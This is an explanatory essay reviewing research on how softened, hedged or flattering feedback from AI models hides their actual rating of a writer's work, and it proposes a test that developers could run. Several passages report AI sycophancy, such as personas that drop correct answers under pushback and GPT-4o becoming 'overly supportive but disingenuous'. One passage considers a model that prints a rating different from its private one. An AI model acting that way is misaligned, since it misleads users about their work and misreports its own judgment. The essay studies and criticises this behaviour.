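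In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers give an invented example in which the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's estimate is 95%. If the reader's estimate is a guess at the model's confidence, the recovery error is 49 percentage points.

The main results compare each set of numbers with the truth, not with each other. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

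calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence in the band − share correct in the band|

Readers had a much larger calibration error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For example, suppose readers are about 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

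Steyvers and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

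The models' internal numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of that information reached the readers. The same kind of failure occurs when an author can't tell which of two drafts the model prefers.

Readers responded to differences in confidence when the wording expressed them. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident they were. The 179 participants gave the lowest estimates after the first phrase and the highest after the last. The researchers then simulated a more honest model by keeping only the estimates for which the phrase happened to match the model's real confidence. In this subset, readers made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

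The readers' main problem in the first experiment seems to have been the wording, and clearer wording helped without any training. But these were simple phrases at the start of an answer, and readers might do worse with hedges scattered through a page of criticism. The models are also old, and newer ones may express confidence differently.

Participants were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of feedback, a detailed assessment of a story could seem more certain than it is.

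### The same hedge in two languages

People may respond differently to a hedge depending on the language they read it in. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. They read only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

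Participants relied on answers more often in Japanese than in English, whether the opening was weak, moderate or strong. The same people answered in both languages, so the reason can't simply be that Japanese speakers are more trusting. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

Bayes' rule suggests one explanation. Hedges are common in Japanese even when a speaker is fairly sure, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt than it is in English. GPT-4o followed the same custom, and 59% of the confidence phrases it produced in Japanese were weak ones. A cautious-sounding model could therefore be just as risky to rely on. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often readers relied on strongly worded answers by how often such answers were wrong:

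| GPT-4o | Readers relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Relying on an answer isn't quite the same as thinking the model is sure of it. A participant might have recognised the doubt in a Japanese hedge and still decided not to look up the capital of Kiribati. But if people discount hedges more in Japanese, hedged criticism could be clearer to Japanese readers than to English ones. An author who ignored the "perhaps" in "perhaps the ending doesn't work" would take the fault seriously. With hedged praise, though, the author might ignore the only sign that the model had reservations.

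### Revising with softer feedback

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested feedback on people's own writing. They gave GPT-5.4 mini four personas. The objective persona had to put accuracy before agreement. The soft-sycophantic persona had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona had to agree and never tell users they were wrong. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

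Each of 198 people worked with one persona on two emails, a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones and another about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback, and revised the draft themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which persona had given the feedback.

| Persona | Average words added | Average gain in score | Final score compared with baseline (95% confidence interval) |
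|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
| Baseline | 8.9 | 0.29 | |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

People who worked with the objective persona added about eight more words than those who worked with the soft-sycophantic one, a statistically significant difference. Final scores didn't differ detectably, but the confidence intervals include differences half the size of the average gain, which was only 0.30 points. Nobody revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

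There are also reasons to expect small differences in this experiment. Every persona had the same additional instructions to help participants improve their own writing, with permission to point out problems such as unclear wording, grammatical errors and missing information, so even the hard-sycophantic persona may have mentioned some faults. A written complaint about headphones is also much easier to fix than a story whose ending doesn't work.

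The experiment ended when people submitted their final emails. It didn't measure how good they thought their emails were or what rating they thought the model would give.

Praise seemed to be a hindrance in a study of 321 Japanese high-school students. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write six kinds of feedback on the possible answers to seven multiple-choice biology questions. The plain version stated whether the answer was right and explained the gap in the student's reasoning. The other five each added something, such as highlighted keywords, a list of steps, or praise and encouragement.

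The praise mostly replaced the correction it was supposed to accompany. Only 2 of the 37 praise-heavy texts identified the student's error, compared with 28 to 32 in each of the other designs. Twenty of the praise-heavy texts also gave no concrete guidance on what to revise, a fault the researchers found in none of the other designs. Omitting a specific criticism is a more serious problem than hedging it, because readers can't infer what the model left out.

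After a wrong answer, 48.6% of students who got praise-heavy feedback chose correctly on their next attempt, compared with 64.2% of those who got the plain version. Students who got a list of steps did no better, at 46.9%, even though 32 of the 37 texts in that version identified the error. Leaving out the error may therefore not fully explain the lower rate after praise. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that extra material of any kind may have given students more to process. That could also explain part of the harm from praise.

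As in most of the sandwich trials, these students had other evidence of how they had done. They had to keep answering each question until they got it right, so they knew when an answer was wrong even if the model had warmly praised their thinking.

### What people like and what they believe

People often prefer the softer model. Naveed and Fain had another 200 people talk with one of the same personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. These people received no writing feedback, so their ratings reflect how they felt about the personas in a debate.

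Participants gave the objective persona an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. The objective persona scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The baseline and the two sycophantic personas didn't differ significantly on any of these measures.

A separate test showed that those ratings had little to do with reliability. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona still ended up with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. The people who rated the personas never saw this test, so they didn't knowingly choose the less accurate model.

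People may have given the objective persona low ratings because they disliked its curt manner more than its frank disagreement. Its instructions also called for brief answers without unnecessary praise. Testing an equally frank but warmer persona would help to separate the two effects.

The biology students, by contrast, had 42% lower odds of agreeing that the feedback was trustworthy when it was praise-heavy than when it was plain. They had a wrong answer to fix, and may have noticed that the praise didn't help them fix it. Readers have no such check on an opinion about the working week, and little on an opinion about a short story.

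People can also adopt a flattering judgment as their own. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a model. Those whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than those whose model didn't. They were less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the model's replies as better. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

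Everyone in that comparison talked to one of the two models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from one model's endorsement and how much from the other's criticism. Either way, people's opinions of their own conduct moved towards the model's apparent opinion. An author who mistakes a softened 3 for a 6 may likewise start to think of the story as a 6.

### Asking readers for the rating

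These experiments asked people whether a statement was true, whether an answer was right, or what they thought of a reply, but none asked them to guess the rating behind a model's feedback on their own work. Steyvers and colleagues' method for studying confidence could be adapted to do this. Researchers would get the model's private rating of each story, have it write feedback with different amounts of softening, and ask the story's author to guess that rating.

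They would also need to ask what rating the author would give the story. Suppose the model's private rating is 3 and two authors both rate their own stories 7 after reading the feedback. One knows the model's rating is 3 but disagrees with it, while the other thinks it is 7. The first author has understood the feedback, so plainer wording might not change their rating. The second has a recovery error of +4, which plainer wording could fix. A question about the story alone, like the accuracy question in *Pushback in a Haystack*, would not distinguish them.

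Strangers could also read the feedback and guess the model's rating. If they guessed 4 where the author guessed 7, the feedback must have contained most of the information, and the author's error more likely came from their hopes or prior opinion of the story. If the strangers also guessed 7, the problem would more likely be the feedback itself.

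## Writing feedback that is both kind and clear

A reply can be gentle without hiding the model's rating. The three replies below respond to the weak short story from the opening example, and the model privately rates the story 3 out of 10 in each case. Italics mark the sentences that would reveal this low rating to the author.

### One story, three replies

The hedged sandwich:

> What a wonderfully atmospheric premise! The dialogue could perhaps be a little more distinct, and you might consider whether the ending feels fully earned. You have a real eye for place, and I'd love to read more.

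The blunt dismissal:

> *This is a bad story, 3 out of 10 at best.* The characters sound the same and the ending makes no sense. *Don't send it to anyone.*

The kind response with a plain verdict:

> The description of the harbour at dawn is precise, and I'd keep it. *The story as a whole isn't ready to send to a magazine. I'd give it 3 out of 10, meaning that one part works but the plot needs rebuilding.* The ending is the main problem, because nothing prepares the reader for the flood. You could hint at the danger on the first page, or end with the quarrel instead. The dialogue is a minor problem, because both sisters speak in the same long sentences, but you could fix that in an afternoon. You choose details well, as the harbour shows, and a new ending will need the same skill.

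The feedback sandwich doesn't state a rating, so the writer has to guess it from the tone. The blunt reply gives a rating but doesn't explain which of the two faults matters more or how to fix them. Its rudeness adds nothing, because "3 out of 10" already shows how bad the model thinks the story is.

Two of the eight sentences in the kind response convey the rating. The other six could be warmer or cooler without changing it. Management writers call the aim of being both kind and clear "benevolent honesty."

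### Stating the verdict early

An author is more likely to see a verdict near the top than one buried in a long reply, as the corrections were in *Pushback in a Haystack*. Putting the verdict early isn't enough to convince everyone, though, since many readers in that study kept their false beliefs even after reading explicit refutations.

General praise before the verdict can also mislead students. West Side Spirit's *Can AI Really Help You Become a Better Writer?* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which teachers opened with such praise. Students got the false impression that their work was already good enough and put less effort into rewriting it. That is close to a recovery error, although the students were judging their own work, not guessing the teacher's rating.

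An early verdict may discourage the author before they reach any encouragement, as happened to Kinne's students when they read the bad news first. The kind response therefore opens with one sentence of praise about one paragraph, then gives the verdict on the whole story. Three sentences of praise would soften the disappointment more, but would also make the story seem better than it is.

### Labelling each fault by severity

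Programmers who review each other's code often mark a comment as "blocking" if the author must deal with it before the change goes in, or as a "nit" if it is minor and the author may ignore it. The kind response makes the same distinction in ordinary words by calling the ending the main problem and the dialogue a minor one.

A model could be more exact by estimating what each repair would achieve:

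severity = rating after the repair − rating now

Suppose a story rates a 3. If a new ending would make it a 6 but better dialogue would only make it a 3.5, the ending problem has a severity of 3 and the dialogue problem a severity of 0.5. Fixing both wouldn't necessarily add 3.5 points. Once the ending works, readers may care more about the dialogue, and fixing it might then add a full point.

The evidence for labels in feedback on writing is indirect. Treglia's student Yvette thought "maybe" made a correction optional, and a label would have made clear whether it was. The AAFP, an association of American family doctors, advises picking the most important teaching point, because people can't absorb too much feedback at once. With labels, a model can mention several faults and still single out one. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing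 tool, Friction, that displays feedback across a draft to help writers decide what to fix first.

Labels can also be wrong, and confidently marking a harmless scene "blocking" could do more damage than a vague remark. Labels also need a stated purpose, because whether a problem is blocking depends on what the author wants to do with the story. A code reviewer decides whether a change goes in, but a story that isn't ready for a magazine may be fine to read to friends. A model that doesn't know the author's purpose should ask, or say which one it has assumed.

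### Giving a rating on a described scale

A numerical score leaves readers the least room to misjudge what the model thinks. Its main drawback is that they may look at the score and skip the rest. In the experiments reported in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), teachers scored students' first drafts but kept the scores to themselves, because earlier research had found that grades can lead students to disregard comments. In *How to Help Students Accept Constructive Criticism*, Wright (2016) advises teachers to return a first draft with comments and no grade, then grade the revision.

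A verdict can be given in words instead of a number. One of Wright's sample comments is that a student's paper "met the basic expectations of the assignment but needs work". The student learns roughly how good the paper is and still has to read on.

Some students use both the scores and the comments. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), students received scored reviews from an AI tool, and some revised their work, ran the review again and saw their scores go up. The paper presents this as a sign that the feedback was valuable. The result suggests that scores hadn't stopped these students from revising, but it is weak evidence of better writing because the same tool gave the advice and graded the revisions.

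Asking a model for a score and comments together may also make the comments worse. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a small open model, in which people preferred the comments the model wrote when it did not also score the essay. A developer could request the score separately and insert it into the reply.

The description of the scale matters because models differ in how harshly they mark. An author can do little with a 3 alone, but "one part works but the plot needs rebuilding" means much the same whichever model wrote it. If repeated private ratings vary widely, the reply should give a range, such as 3 to 5.

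### Making praise specific and leaving out the rest

Specific praise such as "The description of the harbour at dawn is precise" is useful to the author, even if it also softens the criticism, because it identifies something to keep. "Wonderfully atmospheric" could be said of almost any story. The AAFP's advice to doctors who teach warns against vague, insincere praise used as a "smoke screen" for bad news.

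Unearned praise can do harm besides hiding what the teacher thinks of the work. Yeager and colleagues argue that students may take heavy praise for mediocre work as a sign of low expectations. Such praise, meant to ease a student's existing suspicion that the teacher is stereotyping them, could instead confirm it.

Jennifer Meyer, a researcher at the University of Vienna, told ChatGPT to go straight to constructive criticism, with no opening praise, of essays that German secondary-school students had written in English. Chen and colleagues report that students who got this feedback improved their essays by 0.19 standard deviations more than students told to revise without feedback. They were also more motivated (0.36) and felt more positive emotion (0.34). The benefit didn't carry over reliably to a new essay.

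These results show that criticism without opening praise needn't demoralize students, at least compared with no feedback. But as West Side Spirit points out, Meyer didn't compare it with feedback that included praise. Teachers who saw the criticism asked her why it was so negative and wanted the praise back.

Their reaction is a practical problem because teachers decide which tools their students use, and researchers build similar preferences into the standards they use to judge feedback. The rubric in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) lists "too many negative comments" as an example of a condescending tone. Chen and colleagues' rubric rewards feedback that acknowledges the correct parts of an answer, identifies a flaw, offers guidance, doesn't give the solution away and has a suitable conversational tone. Feedback could meet all five criteria without making clear to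 the student how good the answer was.

Leaving out praise can also mislead, since some students, like Treglia's Francisco, take its absence to mean that nothing was good. If a model thinks a passage works, it should say so. If it finds nothing worth praising, it can still describe what the writer seems to be attempting.

### Hedging only real uncertainty

The kind response doesn't say "perhaps" about the ending because the model isn't uncertain about it. Hedges can then signal actual uncertainty, which helped readers judge answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

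People often take "possibly" for tact when the news is serious, so even an honest hedge can be misread. Giving the reason for the doubt makes this less likely. A writer could hear "The plot is possibly too close to a well-known novel" as a gentle accusation, but is less likely to hear one in "The flood reminds me of a well-known novel, but I can't tell whether the resemblance goes further without rereading it."

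Unhedged criticism sounds colder, but a model can make up for this with explanations and suggestions, which soften a criticism without making the fault seem smaller. Writing-centre tutors, who help university students with drafts, sometimes respond as an imagined reader would. Liu and colleagues list this among the techniques that make students think about their writing. For example, "I had no idea a flood was coming, so I wasn't worried for the sisters" criticises the draft plainly without accusing the author of anything.

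### Asking the reader to restate the verdict

Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain a treatment in their own words to check that they understand it. A model could likewise ask an author, "How ready do you think I'm saying this is?" If the author answers "nearly there" when the model meant that it isn't, the model can correct the mistake at once. A similar exercise revealed what Green's student Lovely had misunderstood.

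A question that checks whether the author understood the feedback must ask about the model's opinion, not the author's. Asking what the author plans to do next may work better than asking what the model said, because repeating the model's exact words isn't good evidence of understanding.

Many users would find a comprehension check after every reply tiresome or patronising. A model could check only when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, or when the user seems to have misunderstood. If an author reads the kind response and says, "Great, I'll submit it tonight!", the model should repeat that the story isn't ready.

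### Letting the user choose the level of directness

People want different things from feedback, as Treglia's students did, so any single style would disappoint somebody. In *Adam Grant's 4 steps to making criticism constructive*, Grant recommends asking people whether they want feedback before giving it, because they are less defensive about something they chose. His evidence is that nobody he has asked has ever refused, but people might find it awkward to refuse a professor. A chatbot user who has pasted in a story has already asked for feedback.

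If users can choose the style of feedback, those who need a plain verdict might choose the gentle setting and never see one. To prevent this, the setting should change the amount of warmth and explanation but keep the verdict in every version.

The setting could also change the model's judgment, as notes about users did in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. An author who asks for brutal honesty might get a lower rating as well as a blunter reply. Developers can check by collecting private ratings of the same stories under each setting. If the average falls from 3 to 2 when the user chooses "direct", the setting is changing the judgment too.

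### High standards and the assurance of meeting them

Some researchers have tried to make criticism easier to accept by explaining why the critic is offering it. In *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay and received detailed, mostly negative feedback from a White reviewer. One group got only the criticism, a second also got general praise, and a third got the criticism with a statement of the reviewer's high standards and an assurance that the student could meet them.

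According to Yeager and colleagues' summary of the results, the combination of high standards and assurance, which researchers call wise feedback, made Black students less likely to suspect the reviewer of bias and more motivated to revise. General praise before the criticism worked no better for them than criticism alone. White students' responses didn't change. In further experiments, Black students did not benefit from high standards alone, or from only an assurance that they could do better.

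Those experiments measured motivation by asking students about it. Yeager and colleagues tested behaviour in the classes of three White teachers at an American middle school. In their first study, 44 students aged 12 or 13, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. The teachers commented as usual, and the researchers then randomly attached one of two handwritten notes from the teacher to each essay. One said that the teacher was giving the comments because of "very high expectations" and knew the student could reach them. The other said that the comments were there to give the student feedback. The teachers had written both notes in advance and didn't know which students got which note.

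Students in the first study could choose whether to revise. In the second, with 44 new students, the teachers required a revision and scored it out of 15.

| Outcome | High-standards note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students who revised (first study) | 64% | 27% |
| White students who revised (first study) | 82% | 64% |
| Black students' average revised score (second study) | 11.5 | 9.3 |
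| White students' average revised score (second study) | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Average number of teachers' corrections students made (second study) | 4.9 | 2.6 |

After adjusting for first-draft scores, gender and teacher, the researchers found significant improvements among Black students in both studies, but no significant improvement in White students' revision rate or scores. Black and White students both made significantly more corrections after the high-standards note. The benefit to essay scores was concentrated among Black students who had trusted the school least in earlier surveys.

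These are striking results for one sentence, but the studies were small. The 64% and 27% figures represent seven students and three, out of 11 in each group. Without the researchers' adjustments, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The note had a significant effect only on Black students' revision rates and scores, but its effects on the two racial groups didn't differ significantly, so the evidence that it helped Black students more is weaker than it looks.

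Later evidence is mixed. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tested a similar message against a control message with 94 undergraduates and did not replicate the earlier findings. Both groups trusted the university and their instructors throughout, which may have left little mistrust for the message to remove. In a more encouraging long-term follow-up, the message led to fewer discipline incidents the next year and higher college enrolment more than five years later, according to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts. But the Society for Research in Child Development describes that experiment as a pilot with 88 seventh-graders, apparently the two original groups combined, so it isn't an independent replication.

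In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 teachers for an online course of about five hours on giving kind and clear feedback. They measured the teachers' confidence and understanding but left studying the benefits to students for later research.

The effects of the 19-word note ranged from no significant change to roughly twice as many corrections, depending on the students and the measure. No single percentage could describe these results, though Grant writes that the note made feedback "40% more effective".

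In these experiments, researchers never asked students how good the teacher thought their draft was. The note was about the teacher's motives and the student's ability. Kalkstein and colleagues describe a student who reads criticism and concludes, "My teacher thinks I'm dumb." A student could avoid that mistake about the teacher's opinion of them and still think that a draft the teacher considers a 3 is a 6. An assurance can even cause the mistake about the draft if it replaces the verdict, since "I know you can reach a high standard" might sound like "you're almost there".

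A chatbot also has less basis for an assurance than a teacher does. Yeager and colleagues included only students with average grades of B or C, partly because students with D or F averages might find the note insincere. Wright's examples support the assurance with evidence, such as a student's past assignments. A model that has seen one story can't honestly say it knows the writer will succeed. The kind response instead points to the harbour as an example of a skill the new ending will need, and the writer can check that example.

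### Whether the writer could admit the strategy

Schwarz (2006), in *Does Your Leadership Reduce Learning?*, suggests that managers test a feedback strategy by imagining that they explain it to the other person and ask permission to use it. A manager planning a compliment sandwich would have to tell an employee, Jan, that the opening praise is meant to make her less defensive and less likely to disagree, and that the closing praise is meant to make her less angry. Schwarz thinks this would be absurd and concludes that a strategy is flawed if it works only when hidden.

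Schwarz objects that the sandwich is dishonest and that it makes people trust the manager less, because they discount the praise and feel set up. A manager who steers the conversation to avoid disagreement also loses the chance to learn that the criticism was mistaken. Schwarz would have the manager begin by naming the concern, so that Jan knows from the first sentence that there is a problem. The manager would then propose going through specific examples and likely causes, and ask whether Jan sees any of it differently.

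Schwarz bases this on consulting experience and older work by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, not on a trial of the two openings. The test can also give odd results. It might be embarrassing to announce that you have chosen a quiet moment for bad news, though few people would call that manipulative. The notes that Yeager and colleagues used would also fail the test, because a teacher could hardly tell students that researchers had decided at random who would get a note expressing high expectations.

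The test still helps to separate useful softening by a chatbot from softening that hides a judgment. The chatbot could say aloud, "I've started with the harbour because you should keep it when you rewrite", but not "I've said 'perhaps' so that you won't realise how serious this is". A model may explain its own wording inaccurately, so developers should apply the test to their own instructions instead of relying on the model's account.

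### Whether plain verdicts drive people away

A beginner who gets a 3 may stop writing. Even if the beginner copes, a chatbot that gives a 3 has to compete with one that gives a 7. Kinne's results somewhat support the worry about motivation, and the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective persona support the worry about competition. Developers have felt this pressure. OpenAI said that in a 2025 update to GPT-4o it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up ratings, and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

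That episode is also evidence against flattery as a business strategy. OpenAI said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling. An author who submits a story because a chatbot loved it, and then gets 12 rejections, has a reason to stop believing the chatbot. But many users never get such a clear test of their work and may go on enjoying the praise.

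The evidence that frankness puts people off is also less direct than it seems. The people who rated the objective persona were discussing policy, not their own writing, and in Meyer's study, criticism without praise raised motivation compared with no feedback. Testing whether a plain verdict drives users to a flattering tool would require giving them a choice of tools and following them for weeks.

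When giving feedback to beginners, a model does best to choose a comparison carefully and state it. "As a first story, this is a normal place to start. Compared with what magazines publish, it's a 3" contains both encouragement and a verdict. If the model instead gave the story a 6 without saying that it was grading it as a first attempt, the kindness would be short-lived. The 3 will still discourage some beginners, and a model might reasonably ask those who write only for pleasure whether they want a rating at all.

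### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train Claude and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character. The document calls for Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest, and it counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. By that standard, a model may word a 3 gently but shouldn't make the reply vague to keep the author from noticing it.

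OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and the new version is based on five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version drops most of the earlier rules on style.

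Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three values relevant to feedback. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms.

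The hedged sandwich serves the first two values poorly. A model that says "perhaps" when it has no doubt misstates its uncertainty, and an author who doesn't know the model's rating can't make a well-informed choice about whether to submit the story. But the sandwich is a common social norm, so a model could also use one to be caring. A plain verdict in considerate words would satisfy all three values.

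The previous Spec, from 2025, gave more concrete advice. According to TechYes, it required ChatGPT to give honest feedback rather than empty praise, and constructive criticism when someone wanted a critique of their work. The rewrite may not change much in practice, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

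Anthropic's principle addresses vagueness more directly, while OpenAI's values give more explicit weight to what the user can do with the answer. But a model could sincerely aim for diplomatic honesty, or for care and transparency, and still write a reply that most authors would read as a 6. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

### A test that a developer could run

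A developer can measure that gap by showing people only the feedback, asking them to guess the model's rating, and comparing their guesses with the actual rating.

The developer would first collect stories of widely varying quality, with their authors' permission. The model would then rate each story privately about ten times, and the average would serve as its judgment. Stories whose ratings differ a lot need a separate analysis.

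The model would then write four replies to each story, all with the same faults and the same compliments:

| | Softened wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | The hedged sandwich | A flat list of strengths and faults |
| Verdict | The kind response | The same verdict without hedges or extra warmth |

The design separates the effect of softening from the effect of stating a verdict. Comparing only the sandwich and the kind response can't do this, because those replies differ in several ways at once. If softening causes large errors without a verdict and almost none with one, a model can soften the rest of its reply freely once it has stated the verdict. If softening causes errors in both cases, kindness makes feedback less clear even when the verdict is stated. Later rounds could test severity labels, numerical ratings and settings for directness, one at a time.

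Each reader would see one reply per story and the description of the scale. They would guess the model's rating, give a range they are fairly sure contains it, and name the most serious fault. The stories' writers would do the same and also give their own ratings, so that the developer can distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement. To measure the downsides of clarity, the developer should ask how respectful and useful the reply was, and record whether the writer revised the story and whether blind graders thought it had improved.

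The average recovery error shows whether readers guess too high. A second score shows how much the feedback helps them tell stories apart:

score = 1 − Σ(guess − judgment)² / Σ(average judgment − judgment)²

A reader who guesses the model's judgment of every story exactly scores 1, and one who guesses the average judgment for every story scores 0. In this invented example, the model rates four stories 2, 4, 6 and 8.

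| Replies | Readers' guesses | Average recovery error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened, no verdict | 6, 6, 7, 8 | +1.75 | −0.05 |
| Softened, with verdict | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0 | 0.90 |

The readers without a verdict put the stories in nearly the right order, but their guesses were slightly less accurate than if they had ignored the feedback and guessed 5 each time. If each reader judged one story and individual errors had a standard deviation of two points, the developer would need about 250 readers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in average error.

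Several things could spoil the result. Instructions to be plain might lower the model's rating, so the developer should collect private ratings under each set of instructions. If a reply contains a number, readers can copy it, so the developer should score their guesses against the private rating. Otherwise, a model that gives a private rating of 3 but prints 6 in its reply would get full marks for clarity. Longer replies might seem more critical or more certain, so length should be similar across conditions. The developer shouldn't show readers the right answers during the test, unless the aim is to measure how quickly they learn the model's habits.

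Using a second model as the reader would be much cheaper, but its guesses might not resemble people's. Chen and colleagues had three researchers and OpenAI's o1 score feedback on programming answers, some written by o1 and some by nine teaching assistants. o1 gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did, and earlier research suggests that using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. Those judges were scoring quality, not guessing a rating, but a model that reads other models' feedback too favourably might also guess too high.

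The second model could also recover the first model's rating more accurately than human readers would. Two models trained on similar text may both use "could be strengthened" to mean "poor", while people take it to mean "fair". The test would then show excellent recovery for replies that mislead users. The second model must not see the story either, or it could rate the story itself and ignore the feedback.

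The developer can check for these problems by giving people and the second model the same few hundred replies. If the model's guesses are always about one point higher than people's, the developer can subtract a point and use the model to screen new wordings. If the gap is one point for plain replies and three for softened ones, the model's errors distort the difference the test is meant to measure, and the developer has to use human readers instead.
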